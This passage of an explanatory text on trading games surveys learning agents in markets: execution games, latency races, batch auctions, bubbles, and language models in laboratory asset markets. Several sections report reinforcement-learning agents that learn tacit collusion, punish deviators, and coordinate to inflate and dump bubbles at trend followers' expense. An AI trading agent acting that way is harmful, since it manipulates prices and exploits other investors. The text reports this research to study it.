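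The agreement also requires the dealers to face similar risks of distress. When distress is rare, the agreement fails if one dealer is less than half as likely to need help as the other, however patient they both are. In markets where temporary price impact dominates, it fails if one is less than four-fifths as likely.

Traders are most tempted to break an agreement to cooperate when a forced sale is large, because doubling the sale quadruples the predator's gain while the value of future cooperation stays the same. Carlin and colleagues use this to explain why liquidity is usually good but occasionally vanishes. They cite a newspaper report that Citigroup sold €11 billion of European government bonds within minutes in August 2004 and bought some back at lower prices less than an hour later. Rivals complained that the bank had broken an unspoken agreement not to flood the market.

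### Two learners with the same shares to sell

Two funds that both have to sell face a similar temptation. Suppose each fund has 100 shares worth $10 each and ten periods to sell them. Every share sold permanently lowers the price by $0.001, and η is $0.002. Each fund can sell 10 shares in every period or 20 in each of the first five. The table gives one fund's cost.

| | Rival sells evenly | Rival sells in the first half |
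|---|---|---|
| Sell evenly | $11.00 | $13.50 |
| Sell in the first half | $10.00 | $12.00 |

Selling early is cheaper whatever the rival does, because it avoids some of the rival's price impact. But if both funds sell early, each pays $12 instead of $11. When the funds can choose any schedule, the Nash equilibrium is for each to sell about 24 shares in the first period and 2.5 in the last, at a cost of $11.47.

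In *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2026, first released in 2024), Lillo and Macrì had two agents learn this game using double deep Q-learning, which replaces the Q-table with neural networks. Each agent receives as input the period, its own remaining shares and the latest price, but nothing about its rival. At each of three noise levels, the researchers trained 20 separate pairs, each for 5,000 complete sales, and tested each pair on 2,500 more.

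With almost no noise, both agents in most pairs ended up paying less than in the Nash equilibrium but slightly more than if both had sold at an even pace. At the two higher noise levels, this happened in about half the pairs. In most of the others, one agent sold faster and saved money at its rival's expense. Even the highest noise level typically moved the price by only $0.01 per period, half as much as the agents' own sales would at an even pace.

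An agent trained against a fixed Nash seller learned the Nash schedule, so the algorithm could find the best response to a rival with a fixed strategy. For their benchmark, Lillo and Macrì used a Nash formula that assumes each seller's temporary impact also lowers the other's price, which is not the case in their market. The resulting schedule costs about $11.22 there, less than the true Nash cost of $11.47, so the error makes their test stricter.

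In *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) found that the result depends on what the agents remember. They made both agents trade simultaneously, whereas Lillo and Macrì tossed a coin to decide who went first. They also stopped centring random exploration on the even-pace schedule and let temporary impact affect both sellers. In this market, the Nash schedule costs $13.66, compared with $13.00 for selling at an even pace.

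Agents that chose the whole schedule in advance learned the Nash schedule. Agents that could react to the current price stayed close to it, even when the researchers redesigned the networks to give the price more weight. Only agents that remembered earlier prices and their own earlier trades regularly achieved a combined cost below the Nash level. An agent can work out how much its rival has sold in total from the current price and its own remaining shares. With the history, it can also work out when the rival sold.

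This study's reward formula subtracts the cost of an agent's own temporary impact twice, which favours selling at an even pace. Competitive sellers with that reward would pay about $13.24, so some of the apparent cooperation may be good competitive play in the slightly different game the reward creates.

In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) removed the extra charge and used a different learning method. Both agents paid less than the Nash cost in all ten pairs. To look for punishment, the researchers first found a profitable deviation by training a new agent against a fixed copy of the average schedule. They then forced one of the original agents to make the first trade of that deviation. Its rival sold more in periods 2 to 5 and less later. In all 10,000 test cases, this response cost the deviator more than it had gained, while the rival's own average cost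 barely changed.

The punishment takes place within a single sale, because the agents remember nothing between sales. This punishment is much better evidence of collusion than low costs alone. But the researchers tested only one deviation, and did not train a new agent against a rival that could respond. The market also had almost no noise, and the extra sales were only a few hundredths of a share per period. At Lillo and Macrì's middle noise level, random price movements are typically as large as the permanent effect of selling a whole share, so such small reactions might not persist.

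### When the rivals are a crowd

With hundreds of sellers, tracking every rival is impractical. A mean-field game replaces the rivals with their average and assumes that each trader is too small to affect it. To solve the game, a researcher guesses how fast the average trader sells, works out the resulting price path, and finds the best schedule for a single seller facing those prices. If that schedule matches the guess, the guess is an equilibrium.

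Suppose the average trader has sold M(t) shares by time t and this has lowered the price by γM(t). A seller who ignores risk chooses a selling speed v(t) that keeps

γM(t) + 2ηv(t)

constant, because otherwise moving a share from one time to another would save money. When everyone does this, selling slows exponentially at a rate of γ/(2η). With γ = 0.001 and η = 0.002, it falls by 22% each period, as it does in the game with two sellers.

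A planner in charge of the whole crowd would choose an even pace, because a seller who gets ahead of another's price impact gains only at the other's expense. Mathematicians call this cooperative problem mean-field control. *Actor-Critic Learning for Extended Mean Field Control with Deterministic Policies* (2026) applies a learning algorithm to a version in which sellers also dislike holding shares, and the algorithm quickly approaches the known best result. This is a useful test of the algorithm, but it doesn't show whether sellers with separate interests would learn to cooperate.

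Averaging also makes punishment impossible, because one seller's deviation does not change the average. Mean-field games therefore suit a crowd of small funds better than they suit a predator following one large seller.

*Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Liquidity Games* (Vidler and Kaminka, 2026) simulates 1,300 traders individually and pairs them at random in each round. Each trader offers a quantity of bonds, and the pair trades the smaller quantity. Each Q-learning agent's reward is the volume that would be lost without its offer. Agents with this reward traded more than those rewarded for the whole market's volume. When a trade required the two offers to match exactly, about 70% of pairs succeeded.

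The study describes a way to reward agents for helping the market without letting them communicate. However, its main game gives traders no reason to hold back, because offering everything produces the largest possible volume. A simple program that offered everything scored worse only because the researchers deducted 20% of any excess over the partner's offer. The game also has no prices, so it cannot show whether this reward would discourage predatory trading.

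### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Most of these models fix price impact in advance. In the simulator of Cheridito and colleagues, price impact depends on the quotes of market makers that learn, so the market can become less able to absorb a sale while it is under way, as happened in American markets on 6 May 2010.

At 2:32 p.m., after a day of falling prices, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint report by the US securities and futures regulators that September, its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast the sale went. The program therefore ignored both sides of the trade-off that Almgren and Chriss describe. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size by the company had taken more than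 five hours.

High-frequency trading firms bought many of the first contracts and then sold to reduce their holdings, often to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. If a program sells 9% of volume, a rise in volume from 20,000 to 60,000 contracts a minute increases its sales from 1,800 to 5,400 a minute, even if no new investor has arrived.

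Buy orders in the E-mini book shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The price fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Meanwhile, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' values moments earlier.

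The official inquiry into the 1987 crash, which Brunnermeier and Pedersen quote, described mechanical selling that ignored price and aggressive traders who sold because they expected more of it. The figures from the 2010 flash crash fit predatory trading less well. High-frequency firms were net buyers at first, holding about 3,300 contracts at their peak, and then sold about 2,000 as prices fell. In a 2017 study of trading records, Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and two co-authors found that these firms did not change how they traded during the crash. The firms seem to have sold to limit their own risk, though this still added to the selling.

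The exchange's owner, CME Group, disputed the emphasis on the fund company's program. It pointed out that the program accounted for less than 9% of volume while it ran and sold more than half of its contracts as prices recovered. According to the regulators' report, the program sold about 35,000 contracts during the fall.

In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, known as spoofing. They alleged that his orders had contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud the following year. But he had switched off his main program shortly before the steepest fall. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin concluded in 2017 that his orders were very unlikely to have caused the crash, and attributed it more to the fund's selling program and the fragile market it sold into.

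The size of the program's contribution is still uncertain, because nobody can observe how that afternoon would have gone without it. Its volume rule was dangerous either way, since trading between other programs could make the program sell faster just when fewer investors were willing to buy.

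## The race to trade first

A market maker can lose money to rivals who know no more than it does but act on public news a few millionths of a second sooner. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) modelled this race in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* and traced it to the way most exchanges process orders, one at a time in order of arrival.

### A quote that goes out of date

Everyone in the model can see what a share is worth. Suppose it is worth $100, and one of several fast trading firms acts as market maker, offering to buy one share at $99.98 and sell one at $100.02. Ordinary investors, who are all noise traders, arrive at random and trade one share each. Since nobody has private information, the market maker doesn't need a spread to cover the usual kind of adverse selection.

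Public news now raises the value to $100.10, which makes the offer at $100.02 eight cents too cheap. The firm that made the offer sends a message to cancel it, while every other fast firm sends an order to buy at the old price. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage (latency is the delay between an event and a response to it). If all N firms are equally fast, their N messages reach the exchange together, and it handles them in random order. The cancellation comes first with probability 1/N, so a rival buys at the old price with probability (N−1)/N. That is 80% with five firms and 95% with twenty.

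Let h be half the spread, i the number of investors per minute, j the number of jumps in value per minute and J the size of a jump. The market maker earns i·h from investors and loses J − h whenever a rival hits its quote. Each sniper wins one race in N. Any firm can do either job, so in equilibrium both pay the same:

i·h − ((N−1)/N)·j(J − h) = (1/N)·j(J − h)

which simplifies to

i·h = j(J − h)

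The market maker's income from ordinary investors equals the total gain from hitting stale quotes. With four investors and one ten-cent jump a minute, 4h = 10 − h, where h is half the spread, so h is two cents and the spread is four. (If jumps vary in size, the right-hand side is the average gain from those larger than h.) Investors pay eight cents a minute in total. With five firms, the market maker loses 6.4 of those eight cents to snipers and keeps 1.6, which is also what each sniper earns.

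With ten firms, each earns 0.8 cents, but investors still pay the four-cent spread because the condition that sets it doesn't depend on the number of firms. Extra competitors helped Colliard's learning programs undercut one another, but here they only split the same total earnings into smaller shares.

### Why firms keep buying speed

Suppose there are only two firms, and a faster connection costs three cents a minute. If only one firm has the faster connection, it always wins, either by cancelling its own quote in time or by trading against its rival's. At the four-cent spread, it collects the whole eight cents. The table shows one firm's profit in cents per minute.

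| | Rival stays slow | Rival buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay slow | 4 | 0 |
| Buy speed | 5 | 1 |

Each firm earns more by buying speed, whatever its rival does, so both buy it and each earns one cent instead of four. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it becomes more wasteful as more firms enter. If the connection cost 1.6 cents, firms would enter until there were five, all breaking even, and everything investors paid would be spent on cables, microwave links and engineers.

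Better technology doesn't end the race because the prize, j(J − h), depends on how often and how far the value jumps. If every firm halves its reaction time, their messages still arrive together.

Budish and colleagues found this pattern in data from 2005 to 2011 on two assets that track the same American share index, a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York. Over an hour the two prices moved almost perfectly together, but over a millisecond they were nearly uncorrelated because one moved before the other. The typical opportunity to profit from the gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the profit from each opportunity barely changed. They estimated that this one type of trade was worth about $75 million a year.

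### Counting races in London

If five firms race to hit a stale quote, ordinary exchange data show the one trade that succeeds but not the four failed attempts. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained the London Stock Exchange's complete message traffic, including failed attempts, after Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to request it. The data contain 2.2 billion messages and cover 350 large companies over 43 trading days between August and October 2015.

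The researchers counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same stock, at the same price and on the same side, at almost the same moment. At least one had to succeed and at least one had to fail, and they could not all be trying to cancel orders.

Each stock in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by five to ten microseconds (millionths of a second). Races accounted for 22% of trading volume in these stocks. The average race was worth only about £2, and roughly a fifth of races lost money, measured by the price a second later.

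Six firms won 82% of the races. They took about 80% of the quotes that were hit but had posted only 42% of them, so much of the money came from slower participants. The model allows for this. A slow market maker in the earlier example loses eight cents a minute because its quote is hit at every jump, but it earns eight cents a minute from investors. It breaks even at the same four-cent spread, and the investors bear the cost.

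Aquilina and colleagues estimate that race profits amount to 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value traded outside races. Investors paid an effective spread, which measures trading costs against the midpoint between bid and ask, of just over three basis points. Eliminating the races would therefore cut the cost of liquidity by about 17%, or 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. Race profits total about £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, $5 billion in stock markets worldwide.

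The global figure depends on the definition of "almost the same moment", rising from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion as the permitted gap between messages grows from 50 microseconds to three milliseconds. It also assumes that other exchanges resemble London in 2015, and nine weeks of data are weak evidence for that.

Newer measurements support the timescale of these races better than their cost. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) finds similar microsecond gaps between orders for Chicago futures. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) finds that reaction times cluster around 29 microseconds, close to the fastest the exchange's systems allow. Both studies rely on public feeds, which omit attempts that lost the race.

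*A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) tracks arbitrage made up of several linked trades on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The most common delay between the first two trades shrank from 70–80 milliseconds to under 10. Profit per arbitrage also fell, whereas it held steady in the futures data.

### What investors gained from automation

Electronic trading has greatly improved markets, despite the cost of the race. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began to update its quotes automatically, a few stocks at a time, which let Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld separate the effect of algorithmic trading from other changes. Aldridge reports that they found algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. Aquilina and colleagues agree that electronic markets have cut trading costs overall, and say that ordinary households need not worry about the race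 when they save for retirement.

Most of the fall in costs, however, came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms measured their advantage in microseconds. Good evidence shows that computers make markets more cheaply than people do, but it does little to show whether a computer that reacts in five microseconds serves investors better than one that takes fifty. A market could keep automated market makers and still get rid of the race, as the proposed reforms try to do.

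### Trading in batches

Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, held perhaps every tenth of a second. The exchange collects sealed orders during each interval, then executes every trade at the single price where supply meets demand.

A firm that is 100 microseconds faster than its rivals can now exploit its lead only if news arrives in the last 100 microseconds of an interval, or about one time in a thousand. The rest of the time, all the firms get their orders in and have to compete on price. When they compete for the stale offer at $100.02, a firm that bids $100.05 loses to one that bids $100.06, and so on up to the share's new value of $100.10. The market maker then receives that full value even if its cancellation comes too late. In the model, this removes the only reason for a spread. A real market would still have a spread, because batching does not protect market makers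 from customers with private information.

Wah, Hurd and Wellman (2015), in *Strategic Market Choice*, collected objections to batch auctions. Some critics expect traders to race to place the first order in each batch, or to scramble just before it closes. The researchers reply that an exchange can ignore arrival times within a batch, and that traders can't pick off sealed orders because they can't see them. Others doubt that exchanges could run such auctions, although many already open and close the day with one. The objection that investors give up some immediacy is harder to dismiss. Taiwan's futures exchange started with batches of 30 seconds in 1998, shortened them to 20 and then 10, and moved to mainly continuous trading in 2002. Those intervals were at least a hundred times longer than the tenth of a second that Budish and colleagues suggest, so the case is better evidence of impatience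 with long waits than of how investors would react to such short ones.

Exchanges may also have little reason to change. According to the investment firm a16z crypto's summary of a talk by Budish, modern stock exchanges make their money from data and speed instead of trading fees. An exchange that made speed worthless would give up part of its income.

### Speed bumps

A speed bump keeps continuous trading but delays some or all messages. Delaying every message equally doesn't change who wins a race at a single exchange, because the messages still arrive in the same order. To affect the outcome, the speed bump has to favour some orders over others. The American exchange IEX holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds but updates the prices of certain resting orders without delay, so those orders are no longer stale when a sniper's order arrives.

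Other designs delay only orders that would trade immediately and let cancellations through without delay. If the delay exceeds the differences in speed between firms, the probability that a rival trades against a stale quote falls from (N−1)/N to zero. Critics object that market makers could then post attractive quotes and withdraw them whenever they saw a large order coming. In 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rejected such a delay, proposed by the exchange Cboe EDGA.

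Random delays are a third approach. The currency platform ParFX held each order for between 20 and 80 milliseconds. If every delay in that range is equally likely, a firm with a one-millisecond lead beats a single rival only about 52% of the time. But a firm that sends ten copies of its order against a rival's one gets the shortest delay 91% of the time, so the platform has to prevent duplicates or the advantage will go to firms that send the most copies. Wah and colleagues make a related argument against randomising the closing time of a batch. They say it spreads the chance of a last-moment advantage over the whole interval without changing the advantage's expected value.

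### Testing market rules on simulated traders

Exchanges seldom let researchers experiment on them, so much of the evidence on these reforms comes from simulations. Wah and Wellman (2016), in *Latency arbitrage in fragmented markets*, simulated a share that trades on two exchanges. Investors see prices from the other exchange only after a delay, and an infinitely fast arbitrageur profits whenever the two prices cross. The investors are "zero-intelligence" traders, which demand a random profit margin on each order, but Wah and Wellman chose the ranges for these margins by searching for an equilibrium. The arbitrageur reduced the total gains from trade and harmed liquidity. Periodic batch auctions eliminated the arbitrage opportunities and brought further gains from trade.

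Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the model in *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage* and ran each experiment 500,000 times. They found that the conclusions about splitting a market between exchanges depend on when an investor accepts a price already on offer instead of posting its own, a detail that the original paper covers in two sentences. In code released by the original research group, investors checked only their home exchange and then bid everything the share was worth to them. If such an order was sent to the other exchange because of stale information, the investor could lose its whole profit. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues thought it more natural for investors to check both exchanges and bid only the price they saw.

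The table gives the average gains in one of the settings, with a delay of 100 time steps in the split market.

| | Original study | Replication with more sensible investors |
|---|---|---|
| One exchange: investors' gains | 10,383 | 10,425 |
| Two exchanges and an arbitrageur: investors' gains | 5,919 | 11,087 |
| Arbitrageur's profit | 3,487 | 477 |

In the original study, splitting the market and adding the arbitrageur reduced investors' gains by more than two-fifths. In the replication, the same changes slightly increased their gains. The arbitrageur still did harm in most settings compared with a split market without one, so that finding is more robust. An earlier replication, *Agent-Based Model Exploration of Latency Arbitrage in Fragmented Financial Markets* (Duffin and Cartlidge, 2018), had a similar result. It gave the investors in a 2013 version of the model a slightly smarter strategy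 and concluded that split markets benefit from latency arbitrage. The SEC said in 2024 that market simulations were not mature enough to guide its policy, which is understandable given these reversals.

Wah and colleagues asked whether anyone would choose a batch market if a continuous one were also available. They simulated 21 fast traders and 21 slow ones. The fast traders arrived twice as often, so they acted on fresher information. Slow traders tended to move to the batch market to escape the fast traders, who followed because they profit from slow traders' stale orders. In one setting, slow traders together gained 5,251 when everyone used the continuous market and at least 6,202 when everyone used the batch market. Fast traders gained about 4–5% less in the batch market.

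Every equilibrium found in the study put all the traders in the same market. In three of the four settings, it could be either market, because the choice of market is a strategic complement, and nobody wants to trade where there are no customers. The all-continuous equilibrium disappeared only in the fourth setting, where the batch market already had plenty of other business. A new batch exchange could therefore stay empty even if slow traders would be better off there. The simulation cannot test whether traders would scramble to trade before the close, because its traders cannot choose when to arrive.

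### What a learning agent gains from speed

Even without faster cables, a learning agent can gain speed by learning which public signals make a quote stale and when a quick, rough answer is better than a slow, careful one. In the five-firm example, an agent that became slightly faster than its rivals would raise its profit from 1.6 cents a minute to eight. The extra profit would come entirely from the other firms. The spread would stay at four cents, so investors would gain nothing, even though a developer who judged the agent by its profit would see a fivefold improvement.

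*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) builds this reward into a test for language models. Its simulated exchange ranks agents by response time and gives the faster ones better prices, so an agent can score higher by reaching the same decision sooner. In *Resolving Latency and Inventory Risk in Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead trained a market maker in a simulator with random delays of 30 to 100 milliseconds and a batch auction every half-second. Being a few microseconds faster would rarely help there, so the agent has to profit in other ways. *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment* (2026) concludes more generally that supervisors should examine which behaviour a market's rules make profitable, as well as what the agents do.

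Changing the rules doesn't determine what agents will learn under them. A batch auction protects market makers with stale quotes only if the other firms bid the price up to the share's new value, and Colliard's programs often failed to learn a similar kind of price competition. If learning agents settled on bids of $100.05 for the share worth $100.10, the market maker would still lose five cents instead of the original eight.

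## Price bubbles and the traders who profit from them

The informed trader in Kyle's market stops buying before the price reaches the asset's value. But when other investors buy just because the price has risen, an informed trader can profit by pushing the price above that value and then selling to them.

### Buying ahead of the trend

Positive-feedback investors buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Some expect trends to continue, and others follow stop-loss rules or have to sell when lenders demand more collateral. Barberis and Jin suggest that trial-and-error learning is another cause of this behavior. An investor who learns only from results, as a Q-learning agent does, puts a higher value on owning shares after a good year and buys more.

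In 1990, Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann showed how informed speculators can exploit trend followers. Suppose a share is worth $100, and speculators learn in period 1 that good news will raise its value to $110. Everyone hears the news in period 2, and the share pays out its value in period 3. Value investors hold one fewer share for every dollar the price is above what they think the share is worth. Trend followers buy half a share for every dollar the price rose in the previous period.

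Without speculators, the price stays at $100 in period 1 and moves to $110 in period 2. The trend followers do nothing, because they have no earlier rise to follow.

Suppose the speculators buy in period 1 until the price is $110. In period 2 the trend followers respond to the $10 rise by buying five shares. Value investors will go without five shares only if the price is $5 above value, so the price rises to $115. Anyone who bought at $110 can sell at a profit, which attracts more early buying. If that raises the period 1 price to $115, the period 2 price is $117.50. The process ends when the period 1 price reaches $120. The trend followers then want ten shares, which keeps the price at $120 in period 2, so buying early no longer earns a profit. Each share then pays $110, and the trend followers lose $100 in total.

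A lone speculator would stop at $110, sell ten shares at $115 and make $50. Competition among speculators eliminates that profit, and they earn money only by selling short at $120 before the price falls.

If each $1 rise in price makes value investors sell one share and trend followers buy b shares, news worth $10 moves the price by $10/(1−b). That is $20 in the example, but $50 when b is 0.8. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that speculators who destabilise prices must buy high and sell low, and so lose money. In De Long's model, speculators profit from destabilising prices because other traders buy at the top.

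The result holds only if the value investors are too cautious to sell without limit at $120 and the trend followers keep following a rule that loses them money. De Long and his co-authors justify the value investors' caution by making the final payout risky.

### Waiting for the others to sell

The speculators in De Long's model know when to sell. In 2003 Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier studied traders who know that a price is too high but not when it will fall. These traders discover the overpricing one after another, and none knows how many found out earlier. The bubble bursts only once a certain fraction of them have sold, and no single trader is large enough to burst it alone.

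Suppose a share's price starts growing 1% a week faster than both the share's value and the return on cash. Traders don't know when this bubble started, and every week is equally likely. They discover the bubble at an even rate over its first 100 weeks, and the price drops to the share's value once half of them have sold. In equilibrium, each trader waits about 19 weeks after discovering the bubble before selling. Half the traders know about it by week 50 and have sold by week 69. The price is then twice the share's value, so the crash halves it.

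One trader's choice looks like this:

| Weeks since discovery | Chance of a crash in the next week | Expected loss from staying | Gain from staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 0.8% | 1% |
| 19 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 30 | 2.5% | 1.3% | 1% |

A trader who has just discovered the bubble may be among the first to know, with the crash up to 69 weeks away, or may have found out just before the crash. Each week without a crash rules out the earliest possible starting dates for the bubble, but also brings the latest possible crash a week closer. The risk of a crash in the next week therefore grows until the expected loss from staying invested for that week equals the expected gain.

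By the time of the crash, 69% of the traders know that the price is too high. If they all sold as soon as they found out, the crash would come in week 50, with the price 65% above value. But each of them could then gain by waiting a little longer than the others. The delay depends on how spread out their discoveries are. If the discoveries took 50 weeks instead of 100, the crash would come in week 29, with the price only a third above value. Abreu and Brunnermeier also note that an event with no bearing on the share's value can burst a bubble if it leads everyone to sell at once.

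### Hedge funds in the technology bubble

In 2004 Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel published a study of American hedge funds' share holdings from 1998 to 2000, using the quarterly reports that large investors must file. Technology shares made up a larger fraction of the funds' portfolios than of the market as a whole. The funds' technology holdings, relative to the market, peaked in September 1999, about six months before technology prices did. They also tended to cut their holdings of individual shares before those shares fell, so they caught much of the rise and avoided much of the decline.

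Two funds show why the technology bubble was hard to time. Julian Robertson's Tiger Management refused to buy technology shares, lost clients as prices kept rising, and announced its closure in March 2000, the month the Nasdaq index peaked. George Soros's Quantum Fund bought them and still held many when they fell. Its manager, Stanley Druckenmiller, said "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," meaning that they had expected the rise to last longer.

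This is good evidence that sophisticated investors may ride a bubble instead of betting against it, but much weaker evidence for either model's explanation of why. The filings leave out short positions, and they don't show whether a fund bought to attract trend followers, waited for other funds to sell, or believed in the shares for a while and then changed its mind.

### Learning agents that plan

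The speculators in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's collusion experiments could not have created a bubble, because each period brought a new asset. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a second study by the three economists, in which speculators can build up a position and sell it later. The market has a few informed speculators, positive-feedback investors, and arbitrageurs with limited capacity to trade against mispricing.

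The speculators are again reinforcement learners, but they now also anticipate how a trade today will change the situation they face later. Goldstein calls their method coupled Q-learning. He calls the earlier agents "reactive" because they only respond to past outcomes.

The $120 example shows why this might help. Buying a share worth $110 for $115 looks like a mistake until the trend followers arrive. A reactive Q-learner can discover the strategy in principle, but it would first have to try the purchase and the well-timed sale by chance, then update its table until the value of the purchase reflected the profit from the sale. If the bubble needs two speculators, each has to do this while the other is still experimenting.

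In the simulations, the planning agents learned to buy together after the asset's value rose, pushing the price well above the new value. They then sold together, and the price came back down. They profited from the positive-feedback investors, who bought as the price rose. They could also do the reverse and drive a price too low. In slides for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, Goldstein (2026) describes the selling phase as a crash-like reversal.

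According to Dou, the planning agents settled on destabilising strategies when feedback trading was strong. This fits De Long's formula, in which a low b leaves little overshooting to exploit. Reactive Q-learners and speculators who were not colluding did not adopt these strategies.

Both studies found collusion, but it had opposite effects on prices. In the first, speculators limited their trading and prices reflected too little of their information, while in the second they traded aggressively and prices overreacted to it.

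#### What holds the scheme together

In De Long's model, coordination would make the bubble smaller, because a single speculator stops buying sooner than competing speculators do. Everyone in that model also knows when to sell. If there are instead a few large speculators and no fixed date when the bubble ends, each one's sale lowers the price for the others, and Dou identifies two obstacles to cooperation.

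A plan to sell gradually becomes hard to keep once the bubble is large. Suppose two speculators hold 20 shares each, each share trades at $130 but is worth $110, and each share sold lowers the price by 50 cents. They agree to each sell ten shares per round for two rounds. If both keep to the plan, each receives $2,400. If one sells all 20 in the first round while its partner keeps to the plan, it receives $2,450 and its partner receives $2,350.

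The other obstacle is that punishment is weak when no large bubble forms. If the price is only $2 above value and each speculator holds two shares, the same rush to sell would cost the partner 50 cents instead of $50. So a speculator who keeps the bubble from growing by holding back during the buying phase has little to fear from a partner who retaliates by dumping shares.

Without communicating, the agents overcame both obstacles with what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules. These resemble the price triggers in the first study, where an unusual price led to a period of more intense competition, but Goldstein notes that a whole price path is harder to sustain. Triggers for both phases would fit this problem, with one to detect too little buying during the rise and another to detect early selling.

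This shows that learning agents can find the strategy in a market designed to include traders they can profitably exploit. How often it would work elsewhere depends on whether trend followers keep trading after they lose money, and on how much capital is available to trade against the speculators.

### Language models in a laboratory bubble

Language models could end up either profiting from a bubble or losing money in it, because their training text describes both the folly of chasing prices and the profits from doing it early.

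Researchers usually study price bubbles in a laboratory market that Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams introduced in 1988. They gave people cash and shares in an imaginary asset, told them what dividends to expect, and let them trade for a fixed number of rounds. Anyone could work out the asset's value, but inexperienced groups often bid the price far above it, and the price crashed near the end.

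Ouyang and Sui ran a version of this market with 14 language models from 2024 and 2025. Each agent starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earns 5% a round, and a share pays a dividend of either 0.40 or 1.00, with equal probability. After 20 rounds, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. The average dividend of 0.70 is 5% of 14, so a share is worth 14 throughout, and the experimenters state this in the prompt. Agents cannot borrow or sell short. In each round they forecast prices, submit orders, and write notes on their plans and lessons for the next round. Trades then execute at a single market-clearing price.

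Most sessions used 20 copies of the same model, and the results depended heavily on which model it was. With DeepSeek V3, the price hardly moved from 14. With Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini, it was typically more than 10 units away. With Llama 3.3 70B, a newer version of Llama, the price stayed within a fraction of a unit of 14, so even models from one family can behave quite differently.

Across the models, agents expected recent price rises to continue. When the latest price was 10% higher, they forecast a return over the next ten rounds that was four to six percentage points higher. They also acted on their forecasts more readily than human investors do. This behavior resembles that of De Long's trend followers.

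Their notes also suggest some speculation. Ouyang and Sui had a language model score the notes from 0 to 1 for twenty habits of thought. When the price was above 14, the score for planning to resell at a higher price was about 0.21 higher than at other times. The score for worrying about when others would sell, which is the concern of the traders in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, rose by only 0.05. However, the scoring model was also given the price and the value, so a high price may have made it more likely to score the notes as speculative.

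#### Changing the prompt

Ouyang and Sui then added an instruction to every agent's prompt that either encouraged or discouraged one of the twenty habits. Without any such instruction, the price averaged 16.96. (Their text describes these figures as scores for the habits, but a score cannot exceed 1, so they must be prices.)

| Habit | Average price when encouraged | Average price when discouraged |
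|---|---|---|
| Believing that this time is different | 22.53 | 14.91 |
| Following momentum | 22.28 | 15.44 |
| Buying in order to resell at a higher price | 22.02 | 15.44 |
| Extrapolating from past prices | 20.15 | 14.73 |
| Overconfidence | 17.88 | 16.14 |
| Loss aversion | 14.09 | 16.80 |

The price came closest to 14 when Ouyang and Sui encouraged the fear of losses, which is a bias, although they present the right-hand column as a way to remove agents' biases. The instructions clearly work, but for ten of the twenty habits, including overconfidence, neither had a statistically clear effect.

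The discouraging prompts also relied on information that real traders lack, since nobody knows the correct value of, say, a technology company. The prompt against momentum told agents to prioritize the share's constant fundamental value, which they already knew was 14. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a shared instruction can inflate a bubble than that it can prevent one.

Greater reasoning effort may make language models somewhat less likely to join a speculative bubble. Ouyang and Sui cite a 2026 study by Álvaro Cartea and three co-authors that found this effect, though some models still joined.

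#### Smaller bubbles than among people

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) used almost the same market, with 30 rounds instead of 20, and also ran it 19 times with human traders. Prices were far higher with human traders than with any of the models. Two models appear in both studies, so their results can be compared directly by how far the price typically was from 14, calculated as the square root of the average squared error.

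| Traders | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Largest error for any model | 5.1 (GPT-3.5) | 10.7 (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Several differences between the studies would lead us to expect the opposite result. Ouyang and Sui told their agents that the share was worth 14, while Henning and colleagues said only that they would buy it back for 14 and warned against paying more near the end. Henning's agents also traded in a longer market, which gave them more time to earn interest and so more cash to bid with.

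Two other differences may matter more. Henning's market restricted orders to a range around the last price (20% either way for human traders), so a few wild bids could not move the price far in one round. Ouyang and Sui's instructions set no such range. Their prompt also showed only the last three rounds of market data, which would make a recent rise more prominent than a longer history would. Neither study tested these features separately, so this explanation is a guess.

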